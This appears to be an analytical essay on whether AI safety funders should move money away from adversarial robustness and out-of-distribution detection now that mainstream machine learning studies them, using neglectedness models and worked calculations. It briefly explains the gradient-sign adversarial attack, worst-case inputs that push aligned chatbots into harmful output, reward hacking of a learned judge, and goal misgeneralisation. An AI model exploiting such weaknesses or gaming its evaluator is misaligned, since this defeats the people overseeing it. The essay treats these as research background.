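# Handing absorbed AI safety problems to mainstream research and moving safety funding elsewhere

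## Safety problems that mainstream research has taken up

Much of AI safety research has become ordinary machine learning. Some problems that drew early interest from people worried about advanced AI now have academic specialists, public benchmarks and regular conference papers. The two main examples are adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail, and out-of-distribution detection, which is the task of recognizing inputs unlike a model's training data.

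This leaves early funders with a decision. Suppose a foundation has supported robustness research at a university for years, and groups it never funded now publish many papers on the same subject. The foundation could give its next grant to the same lab or to a topic that very few people study.

Safety-motivated funding is money that donors give mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Mainstream research is academic and other published machine-learning research that would continue without that money. An absorbed problem is one that researchers once pursued mainly for safety reasons and that mainstream researchers now work on with their own funding and venues. The word "absorbed" fits somewhat loosely, because both of the main examples also have roots outside the safety community.

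The meaning of "safety" is also contested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also document that safety researchers tend to define their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. The foundation's dilemma arises only under this narrower definition, because under the broad one a university group that hardens spam filters is already doing AI safety, and the foundation has nothing to hand over.

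### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the usual example. An image classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line recipe for such alterations. A network has a cost J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong its answer is for input x when the right label is y and the network's parameters are θ. Training changes θ to bring the cost down. The attack leaves θ alone and changes x to push the cost up, by adding

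η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the answer worse. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, and ε sets the size of the change. In their demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that such small changes are enough because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs and the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them, so changes too small to see add up to a different answer.

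Language models have a version of the same weakness. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests that would cause harm. In a 2023 conference paper, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors asked how far that training holds up when an attacker constructs worst-case inputs. The attacker searches for an input that makes the model produce harmful content instead of refusing.

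Any claim that a system is robust depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about who or what attacks the system, by what means and within what limits. In the panda case, the attacker knows the network's parameters, can change each pixel value by at most ε, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In the threat model for a spam filter, the spammer can rewrite as many words as he likes, as long as a person can still read the advertisement.

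Much of this work began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. NIPS, a main machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. Biggio and Roli regard the common belief that the field started in 2014 as a misconception. The field's interest in deep networks began around then, after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. They worked at Google, Facebook and two universities, and their abstract presents the result as a puzzle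 about what networks learn.

Adversarial examples were linked to worries about advanced AI indirectly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. Adversarial examples are not one of the five. The paper puts attacks by malicious people under "Security", in a list of related topics, and mentions adversarial examples under reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

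The argument there is roughly that robustness is relevant to alignment, the effort to keep capable AI systems to their intended goals. Developers often cannot write down what they want as a formula, so they train one network to judge another's behaviour. The judge has blind spots, like any network. Training the other network to score higher is a search for behaviour that the judge rates highly, and the search will find some behaviour that the judge rates wrongly. This can happen without an attacker, because the optimisation itself finds the judge's errors.

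Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave adversarial robustness its own heading. The paper kept the same two reasons for studying it: people can disguise malware to get past a detector, and AI systems can exploit errors in a learned objective.

### Distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) included it among its five problems and illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and does a lot of damage in an office by using the same harsh chemicals.

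They wanted a model to do two things when the data it meets in use are distributed differently from its training data. It should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which many researchers call anomaly detection, serves the second aim by recognising when an input differs from the training data. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) gives a simple example of failure. When an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, receives a picture that belongs to none of its classes, it still assigns one of them with high confidence.

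This looked like a safety problem because the systems were confident even when they were wrong. People switch off or repair a system that fails visibly, but a wrong medical diagnosis made with high confidence never reaches a doctor for review. Some standard remedies could also fail without anyone noticing. Many assume that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same (p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)). Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test this assumption, which usually has to hold in a setting with few or no labelled examples.

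*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did not claim to have discovered these problems. It described the prior work on distribution shift as sizeable, and its references include a 1988 survey of change detection and a good deal of econometrics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts 170 earlier papers surveyed in it. The 2016 paper deliberately chose problems close to existing research. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning. An agenda written with that aim invites mainstream researchers to take it up, so it would be strange to treat its absorption as an accident.

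OOD detection differs from adversarial robustness in that a safety-minded researcher helped start the modern version. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) recalls that in 2016 there was little work on anomaly detection with deep networks, and that models that directly estimated an input's probability did barely better than chance. He and Kevin Gimpel took existing classification datasets and used one as the normal data and another as the anomalies. They showed that a very simple signal, the classifier's confidence in its own prediction, beat the more elaborate models. Hendrycks is describing his own influence, so his account deserves some discount, but it is an example of what early safety work can contribute, namely a test that is easy to run and a baseline that anyone can try to beat.

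### Signs of absorption

Four signs suggest that mainstream research has taken up a safety problem, though there is no official threshold. Funders with no particular interest in catastrophic risk support work on the problem, papers on it appear regularly at the main conferences, it has standard benchmarks, and students enter the area without safety motives.

The number of papers on adversarial examples has almost certainly grown since 2017, when Biggio and Roli put the output at more than 150 in two years. Carlini (2018), in a reading list last updated in November 2019, linked to an unfiltered collection of "1000+" papers. That collection held 13,697 entries when it stopped growing in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, where a research group announced an automatic continuation. These counts follow different rules and don't measure quality, so a growth rate computed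 from them would be spurious. ICLR and ICML, two of the main conferences, still included papers on adversarial perturbations and defences against them in 2025, according to the publication index ML Anthology.

Both topics have standard benchmarks. RobustBench, from 2020, ranks defences against adversarial attacks. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks built with Thomas Dietterich, applies 75 corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather to the ImageNet test images, and measures how well a model trained on clean images performs on them. Fixing the corruptions in advance stops researchers from picking the ones that favour their own method. Benchmarks also make the field easier to enter, since a student who has never heard of reward hacking can download the data, improve on the existing scores and publish.

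Funding is harder to trace, but it matters most to a funder because it bears on counterfactual impact, the difference a grant or a researcher makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. The acknowledgements of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* list a graduate fellowship for Hendrycks from the National Science Foundation, the American public research funder, and another from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives partly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They don't show whether he would have done the same work on the public money alone, which a donor would want to know. The early papers on deep networks came largely from companies, especially Google, which suggests that the topic never depended on safety-motivated funding to exist.

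Students' motives are even harder to trace, because publication lists do not record why anyone chose a subject. Since 2004, students have been able to come to adversarial machine learning through computer security problems such as malware and spam, so it seems likely that many of them start without thinking about advanced AI. This guess is less certain for OOD detection, although medical imaging and self-driving cars give students practical reasons to study it.

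### Absorbed problems can stay unsolved

A problem has been absorbed if mainstream researchers would keep working on it without safety-motivated funding. These signs of absorption do not show that a problem has been solved, and work on both topics has only partly succeeded.

In one of the first defences, Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of a network that reads handwritten digits. A comparable network without this training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, while the new one misclassified 17.9%. This was a large improvement, but the test attack used the same quick method as the training, and when the improved network was still wrong, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. Researchers proposed many other defences in the following years, and others often broke them soon after. According to Hendrycks, only one approach is widely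 thought to have held up over time, a stronger form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared in 2026, twelve years after the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also had basic failures as late as 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues reported that anomaly detectors for large images could not reliably flag previously unseen kinds of pure random noise.

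A funder can therefore make the mistake of assuming that a field needs safety money because its problem is still unsolved, when thousands of papers may be written without that money, or of assuming that the danger is under control because academics are now working on it.

### What the decision turns on

One reason for safety funders to leave a field is that their next dollar may add little if the field already has many researchers and other sponsors. The decision depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work, which can be small even where the average unit has done a lot of good. Funders often use neglectedness, how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, as a rough guide to marginal value.

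The other consideration is that academics may be studying a version of the problem that does not help with alignment, which is a reason not to leave, or at least not to leave entirely. The alignment-specific variant of a problem is the form that matters for keeping capable AI systems to their intended goals. The relevant share, c, is the fraction of mainstream work on a topic that also advances this variant. Thousands of papers mean that the safety problem is getting plenty of attention if c is close to one, but they leave it about as neglected as before if c is close to zero.

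Goal misgeneralisation shows how the academic and safety versions of a problem can differ. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but competently pursues the wrong goal there. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong destination. This is a failure under distribution shift, but benchmarks that use corrupted photographs test for something else. Years later, the academic topics were still only loosely connected to the safety ones. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) criticises earlier studies for treating the connection as an informal analogy, without working out which kinds of shift are relevant to which safety issues.

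## Why extra safety money is worth less in a crowded field

The case for leaving a crowded field is that extra money usually achieves less than earlier money did, because early money tends to pay for the most promising work. Writing this argument out in a few lines of algebra shows which facts it depends on.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often score them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, created this framework, and a career-advice organisation later made it quantitative. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three ratios:

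The good done per extra dollar equals (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar). The last factor shrinks as a field gets more funding, because each extra dollar is a smaller percentage of the total. If the other two factors stay the same, an extra dollar for safety research does less good in a crowded field.

The first ratio, importance, is how much good solving the problem would do. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. The third, neglectedness, is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. An extra million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has one million but adds only 1% to a field that has a hundred million.

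Estimating the value of the next dollar requires a curve that relates funding to progress, usually a logarithm. If R is the annual funding for a problem and w is the problem's weight, which combines importance and tractability, then the value of the work is w·ln(R). Every doubling of R adds about 0.69w. The marginal value is the slope of the curve, w/R, so the next dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the funding and the same weight.

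In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defends this logarithmic curve for areas such as research fields, which contain many unrelated problems. People first solve the problems that give the most benefit for the money, so the remaining ones give less. He found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978 from the history of science, where first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, although researchers disagree about why.

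One of Cotton-Barratt's examples of the law is medical research. If spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending buys about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy, and that 3% costs more dollars every year. He offers the law as a first approximation and expects it to fail at the very start and the very end of a field.

### Which money counts

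R is hard to estimate for an absorbed problem, because much of the useful work may come from people aiming at something else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study its causes directly, and most of the progress probably comes from ordinary biomedical research, a far larger field that is only partly relevant. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and suggests one could weight it by how well it is directed at the problem.

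A simple way to do so is

R = S + cM,

where S is safety-motivated money, M is mainstream money and c is the relevant share of the mainstream work. The next dollar of safety money is then worth w/(S + cM).

The essay *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to mistakes in such estimates, warns against defining a problem differently for different factors. People often estimate the importance of a broad problem but count only the money spent on it under one narrow label. A funder would make this mistake if they judged robustness by the value of making all AI systems reliable but counted only safety grants as work on it. They would then conclude that the field is far more neglected than it is.

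### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Topic A is crowded, with $5 million a year of safety money and $200 million of mainstream money. Topic B has $10 million a year, all of it safety money. The two topics have equal weights.

Topic A looks twice as neglected as topic B if we count only safety money, but it has more than twenty times topic B's resources if we also count every academic dollar in full. How neglected it really is depends on c, the weight we give each academic dollar.

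Safety funders have 15 million to divide between the two. Let s be the amount that topic A keeps, so that topic B gets 15 − s. The best division makes the next dollar equally valuable in both places, because otherwise someone could do more good by moving a dollar across. This gives

w/(s + 200c) = w/(15 − s)

s + 200c = 15 − s

s = 7.5 − 100c.

At c = 2.5%, s is 5, which is what topic A already has, so no money should move. At c = 5%, s is 2.5, so half of topic A's safety money should go to topic B. At c = 7.5%, s is zero, so all of it should go. For higher values of c, the formula gives a negative s, but a funder can't take out more than it put in, so it should still move all of the money.

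Now suppose topic A matters twice as much. The condition becomes 2w/(s + 200c) = w/(15 − s), so 2(15 − s) = s + 200c, which gives s = 10 − 66.7c. The table compares the two cases.

| Relevant share c | Topic A keeps, equal weights ($m) | Topic A keeps, A's weight doubled ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 5 (no move) | 8.3 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 7.5% | 0 | 5 (no move) |
| 10% | 0 | 3.3 |
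| 15% | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the advice goes from "stay" to "leave entirely" as c rises from 2.5% to 7.5%. Only a very careful reader of the academic literature could tell those two figures apart. Doubling the weight raises the thresholds to 7.5% and 15%. If c were 50%, leaving entirely would be right in both cases, and if c were 1%, topic A should receive more safety money than it does now.

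When the two topics have equal weights, replacing the logarithm with any other curve with diminishing returns leaves the thresholds unchanged, provided both topics have the same curve. This is because the next dollar is equally valuable in each topic exactly when their resources are equal. The shape of the curve matters when the weights differ. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found something closer to a square root in young fields. With a square root and a doubled weight for topic A, full exit becomes right only when c reaches 30%.

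Under logarithmic returns with equal weights, total value depends on the product of the two topics' resources. At c = 5%, the present split gives 15 × 10 = 150 and the best split gives 12.5 × 12.5 = 156.25. This improvement of about 4% is equivalent to a new gift of roughly $0.4 million to topic B, and even small switching costs could cancel it. At c = 20%, a full exit raises the product from 450 to 600. That is equivalent to giving topic B another $3.3 million, which could justify considerable disruption.

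Leaving by mistake can do more harm than staying by mistake. If safety funders leave topic A completely and c turns out to be 1%, the product falls from 70 to 30, a loss equivalent to cutting topic B from 10 to 4.3. If they stay and c turns out to be 7.5%, they miss a gain worth only $1.25 million to topic B. The logarithm exaggerates the loss from leaving, since it falls without limit as a field's resources approach zero, but leaving by mistake is also worse under the square-root curve. This is a reason to be careful about leaving when c is very uncertain and could be tiny.

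*ITN 201* adds two cautions. First, estimates often leave out past spending, which has already paid for the easy results. Topic A would look more crowded if it had a decade of academic work behind it. Second, a popular field can contain a part that almost nobody studies, and that part should be treated as a separate problem with its own weight and resources. A funder might find that attacks on image classifiers are crowded while few people work on the robustness of networks that judge other networks' behaviour. For that narrower topic, c could be close to zero, and the calculation would favour giving more.

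### Whether someone else replaces the money

Mainstream funders may replace part of the money that safety funders withdraw, which the calculation has so far ignored. Suppose they replace half of whatever a safety funder withdraws from topic A, and that the replacement work is equally relevant. At c = 2.5% and equal weights, the original calculation gave no reason to move money. With half the money replaced, the best choice is to move all the safety money from topic A to topic B. Topic A then has 5 million of relevant mainstream work plus 2.5 million of replacement money, and topic B has 15 million. Putting a dollar back into topic A would add only half a dollar there, worth 0.5/7.5, which equals the 1/15 that the dollar is worth in topic B.

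The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption about relevance. When a safety grant ends, a public science agency may keep the laboratory open and pay for ordinary academic robustness research, but only the fraction c of that research counts as safety work. At c = 2.5%, an agency that replaced every dollar would restore 2.5 cents' worth of safety work for each one. A funder therefore can't conclude that it is replaceable just because the lab will survive. It would also have to know whether the lab would keep working on the same questions.

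The impact of a donation also depends on what the money it displaces does instead. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example in which a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets. Without the charity, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on the nets, but it instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual impact is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus the $250,000 worth of good the department does elsewhere, which comes to $750,000.

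The same reasoning applies in reverse when a safety funder leaves. If a public agency replaces the funding with money that would otherwise have gone to unrelated computer science, the departure draws new money into the topic and safety loses little. If another safety foundation replaces it, that foundation must take the money from some other safety project, which cancels part of the apparent saving.

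Cotton-Barratt points out that if researchers don't do a piece of work now, they will probably do it eventually, so the main benefit of funding it today is getting it sooner. In a busy academic field the wait may be short, but even a short delay can matter a lot for safety work, because a result that arrives after developers have deployed the system in question may be of little use.

A grant may instead attract other donors. Donny Feng makes this argument about neglected areas in an April 2026 forum essay: a new funder draws attention to a topic, and others follow. One more grant is unlikely to do this in a field that already gets plenty of attention. That seems true of adversarial robustness, which is already familiar and has well-known benchmarks.

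### Does a small budget mean a good opportunity?

Several essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, criticise using neglectedness to choose causes. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (sbehmer, 2018) starts from an extreme case in which all other donors share your values and know at least as much as you do. They will already have moved money from worse causes to better ones until the next dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. A cause's budget then doesn't predict how much good the next dollar will do there, and causes with no money are probably the worst.

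Real donors are only partly like this, but to the extent that they are, a topic's small budget may mean that sensible people considered it and decided not to fund it. In sbehmer's model, you can see only part of a cause's weight, and other donors can see the rest. If they give more to causes where that hidden part is larger, better-funded causes tend to have higher weights, and marginal value falls with crowding more slowly than w/R implies.

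For an absorbed problem, this objection applies mostly to the safety money. Companies and public agencies pay for robustness research because they want to stop spam and malware, or to understand how networks learn. The size of M reflects those aims, so it is weak evidence of the topic's value for alignment. Topic B is more suspect because all its money comes from people who share the funder's goals. If they have kept it at $10 million for years, they may have noticed that its weight is low. The funder should ask them why they haven't given more.

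sbehmer recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, for instance because they care less about who benefits. 80,000 Hours makes the same qualification, and thinks that future generations are the clearest case of something that society undervalues. This fits safety research on future AI systems fairly well. It is a better reason to prefer topic B than its budget alone.

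*Against neglectedness* makes a more basic objection, that the framework's middle terms add nothing because the percentages in the three ratios cancel, leaving only good done per extra dollar. The middle terms are also undefined for a problem that nobody has worked on, because no percentage increase can start from zero. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) replies that one should read the ratios as derivatives, or slopes at a point, which lets the returns curve have any shape, including one with a set-up cost at the start.

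This reply keeps the algebra valid but makes neglectedness much less convenient to use. A budget is easy to look up, but the funder now needs to know the whole curve, which by the reply's own account people rarely do. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, likewise argues that curves differ in scale and shape, so one can't infer the value of the next dollar from past spending alone. A large problem should run out of good projects more slowly than a small one. If robustness is much larger than topic B, a calculation that gives both the same curve overstates the case for leaving robustness.

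None of these essays offers an easier way to decide where the next dollar should go. *Everything is neglected* (2026) makes the more practical suggestion that donors compare a cause with the alternatives they are considering, since almost every cause gets less than it should. The calculation with topics A and B does this, but it is useful only if topic B is well chosen.

### Fields where extra money is worth more

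In some fields, the next dollar does more good than the one before it. Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve. Early money achieves little because it pays for equipment, training and mistakes. Progress then speeds up, and returns diminish only later. His main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment still lowers costs and encourages grid storage, which makes additional panels more useful. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes a similar case for joining large social movements.

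sbehmer gives a reason why charitable fields might get stuck on the early part of such a curve. A company with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals, so it soon grows past that stage. A research institute in the same position would have to persuade donors that its next million will do more than its last, which is hard to demonstrate.

80,000 Hours still thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, though increasing returns might exist at very small scales, more commonly within single organisations than across a field. Solar power is also an imperfect comparison for research, because panels get cheaper as a factory makes more of them, while a second proof of the same theorem is worth almost nothing. Research does have set-up costs, though, and Šimčikas (2020) argues in *A cause can be too neglected* that these costs make the most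 neglected causes less attractive than they look.

Topic B may be at this stage. Suppose it needs $14 million a year before it produces anything useful, because someone must first build test environments and train supervisors. At c = 5%, the best amount to move in the earlier calculation was $2.5 million. That would bring topic B to $12.5 million and achieve nothing, while moving $4 million would be enough for useful work to begin. If topic B needs $30 million, moving all $5 million would be a waste unless other donors join in. Increasing returns therefore weaken the case for small, gradual transfers and give a funder reason to ask what the new field could do with a particular sum.

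*Against neglectedness* suggests that some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield nearly all their value when the last piece is in place. If solving such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, the essay argues, each hour contributes equally and diminishing returns hardly matter, even in a crowded field. Robustness could be partly this kind of problem, since an attacker needs only one weakness.

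Even so, an extra dollar is worth less in a crowded field if the main benefit is finishing sooner. Suppose a solution needs a fixed total of relevant spending and the field spends R million dollars a year. An extra million then brings the solution forward by 1/R years. That is about 24 days for topic A, which has $15 million a year of relevant spending at c = 5%, and about 37 days for topic B, which has $10 million. This 1/R result doesn't depend on assuming logarithmic returns. But if dangerous systems might arrive before the work is complete, the chance of finishing in time matters instead, and the topic closer to completion may deserve the money even if it is crowded.

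### Exceptional projects in ordinary fields

The formula describes a typical next grant, but actual grants vary enormously. *Against neglectedness* claims that a few people doing unusual things solve most problems, and that a person's fit with a field can outweigh any diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this, writing that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the median impact. Its scoring system lets personal fit change a comparison by a factor of 100.

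If 5% of the academic work is relevant (c = 5%), the next dollar in topic A does two thirds as much good as in topic B, so a robustness project only has to be one and a half times as good as a typical one to deserve the money. At c = 20%, it has to be four and a half times as good, and if all the academic work is relevant, about twenty times. Some projects will easily meet the lower thresholds, and a rule against all grants in crowded fields would exclude them.

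Exceptional projects in a crowded field don't necessarily justify keeping safety money there. Less crowded fields have exceptional projects too, so the best available grant in one field should be compared with the best in the other. Other funders are also most likely to support outstanding academic projects. The exceptions worth keeping are therefore projects that are unusually good for safety and that an academic review panel would find odd or unpublishable.

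Researchers can make the same calculation with years of work in place of dollars. Feng adds that a field can have plenty of money and still lack a particular skill. Someone with that skill may do a lot of good there even if another grant would do very little.

### When everyone expects someone else to do the work

Counterfactual reasoning can mislead a group whose members all use it. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Either would have invented it without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. If both had known this and worked on something better instead, there would have been no calculus, at least for a while.

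He proposes the Shapley value instead, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. It gives each contributor the average of what they would add on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit, because each adds everything if he comes first and nothing if he comes second. The shares always add up to the total. In a similar case, three qualified applicants compete for a post worth 100 units of good. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because another could take the job, but the Shapley value gives each of them 8.33 and the organisation that created the post 75. A student who joins a crowded research field is in roughly the applicants' position.

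In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim illustrates this with three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team succeeds while the other two fail is 12.5%, so each team counts only an eighth of a vaccine's value as its own. Together they claim 37.5% of the value, although the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. If a vaccine is worth only three times what funders require to justify the cost, each team's share falls below that requirement, and all three might give up on an excellent investment.

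A commenter on the essay replied that 12.5% is correct if the other two teams are certain to go ahead, but wrong if they are making the same calculation, because their participation is then uncertain. On this view, the error comes from misjudging what others will do, and teams with the same goals can fix it by talking to each other.

The commenter also found a case where the Shapley value gives poor advice. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt to develop it costs 2. One or two teams produce an expected net value of 2, but three produce only 1. Each of the three teams then has a share of a third, which is positive, so all three go ahead and the group gets half the value it could have had. Another commenter replied that a positive share only means an attempt is better than doing nothing, and that each team should compare it with its other options. That is fair, but it makes the rule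 much less simple.

The two sides nearly agree on a test, which Manheim takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. The Shapley value is useful while other people's decisions are still open, and simple counterfactuals are better once those decisions are fixed. Manheim thinks large donors usually face open decisions, because they deal with the same partners every year and each adjusts to the others. He mentions that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates how much less other health funders give because of its grants.

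By this test, a safety funder can treat most academic spending on robustness as fixed. A national science agency is unlikely to change its computer-science budget because a foundation moved $5 million, so the simple counterfactual applies. The funder can't treat other safety funders' spending as fixed. Suppose that two safety funders each give $2.5 million to topic A, with c at 5% and equal weights. The best plan is for one of them to move its money to the other topic. If each assumes that the other will stay, both move, and the product of the two topics' resources goes from 15 × 10 to 10 × 15. The value is then the same as before, so they lose the whole gain from reallocating unless they agree beforehand which of them will stay.

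## How much academic work counts towards the safety problem

A change of a few percentage points in c, the share of academic work on a topic that counts towards the safety problem, can reverse the advice on leaving a crowded field, but no one seems to have measured c for a real topic. The available evidence is a rough model of academic AI research as a whole, some counts of papers by subject, and a few researchers' subjective scores for individual research areas.

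### Leech's headcount

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, wrote a forum essay called *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He thought effective altruists, who had been treating AI safety as a tiny field, were missing academics who do relevant work under other names, often without thinking about advanced AI. For example, he quotes a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on AI safety.

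His model starts from the number of academic computer scientists who work on AI, which he puts at 84,000 to 103,000. Four percentages then narrow this down to the part that helps with controlling very advanced AI:

- C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that makes present-day systems safer.
- CS is the share of capability work that also makes present-day systems safer.
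- SL is the share of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

The relevant fraction of the whole field is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Robustness is Leech's classic example of work that belongs to both capability and safety. If noise can reliably break a system, the system is both unsafe and less capable.

SL appears in both terms, so SR equals SL × (C × CS + S), and any error in SL changes SR by the same proportion. With made-up inputs of 80% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, SR is 0.6%, or about 500 of 84,000 academics doing relevant work. Leech also assumes that a unit of this indirect work is worth 80% less than one aimed at the long-term problem, so the 500 count as about 100. A review of the safety community's research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these inputs academia would nearly double the field. If SL were 1% instead, the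 100 would fall to 10.

Leech put his own inputs into an online calculator and warned readers not to trust the resulting averages. He concluded that academics' contribution is at least of the same order as the safety community's. He considered this estimate conservative because he left out industry, non-technical fields and the academic institutes best known for safety. He also gave universities no credit for their senior researchers, their influence on policy or their access to government money.

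For a topic like robustness, which is already present-day safety work, c is roughly SL multiplied by the share left after the discount. With SL at 10% and a discount of 80%, c is 2%, and in the earlier example with equal weights, slightly more safety money would go to the crowded topic. With SL at 50%, c is 10% and all the safety money should leave the crowded topic. The model helps a funder see what matters, but the funder still has to guess SL, and Leech says that none of the parameters is obvious.

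### Does indirect work reach the hard parts?

In a reply to Leech, a commenter called Buck argued for a larger discount. He wrote that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will not help much with some of its core problems. He guessed that the safety community does about 70% of the work, weighted by value. That leaves 30% for everyone else, a bit over 40% of what the community contributes. The two contributions are still of the same order of magnitude, so his guess is closer to Leech's conclusion than the objection suggests. Buck and Leech would differ more on the core problems alone.

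They also disagreed about how much academia had contributed so far. Leech had listed academic work relevant to alignment, including adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. Buck counted nine such contributions over two decades, and noted that Leech considered two pieces of community work from a single year more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than using a headcount, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that would make this possible.

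Another commenter asked how much less useful a project becomes if the researcher has never heard that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He said it might lose only 10% of its impact, but he wouldn't be too surprised if it lost 98%. If this were the only loss, c could be anywhere from 2% to 90%, a range that could support either staying or leaving.

One reply compared AI safety with animal welfare, which nobody would call well covered just because a huge academic field studies animals. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost every cause gets some help from neighbouring work. Such help lowers the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do.

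Todd's point is more reassuring for someone choosing between AI safety and another cause than for a funder choosing between topics within AI safety, because some topics get far more outside help than others. Topics that no hospital or company needs solved get no commercial help. By contrast, a commenter who installs AI models in hospital radiology clinics called distribution shift a huge problem there. His team had to build additional models to catch anomalies and check that each image showed the right body part. He argued that every major company deploying machine learning has similar trouble and a strong commercial reason to fix it.

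The relevant share may also fall as a field grows. One commenter on Leech's essay suggested that a growing field branches out, and more of its work ends up far from alignment unless alignment becomes one of its main topics. New papers might then be much less relevant than the average paper, even if the average is fairly relevant. If that is right, a funder should assume a lower c for the academic work that would replace its grants than for existing work.

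Leech later reviewed his own essay and decided that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." He also expected that industry would come to contribute more to safety than academia.

### What the papers are about

Counting published papers avoids some of the guesswork. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify, from titles and abstracts, 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva set out to show that safety research ignores harms to Black communities, and deliberately used the narrow definition of safety found in AI companies' own policies. That definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and is close to the one under which the funder's dilemma arises.

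The number of safety papers in this sense grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The table shows the main topics of some of the 2,182 papers from the whole period.

| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness, mostly of language models | 127 |
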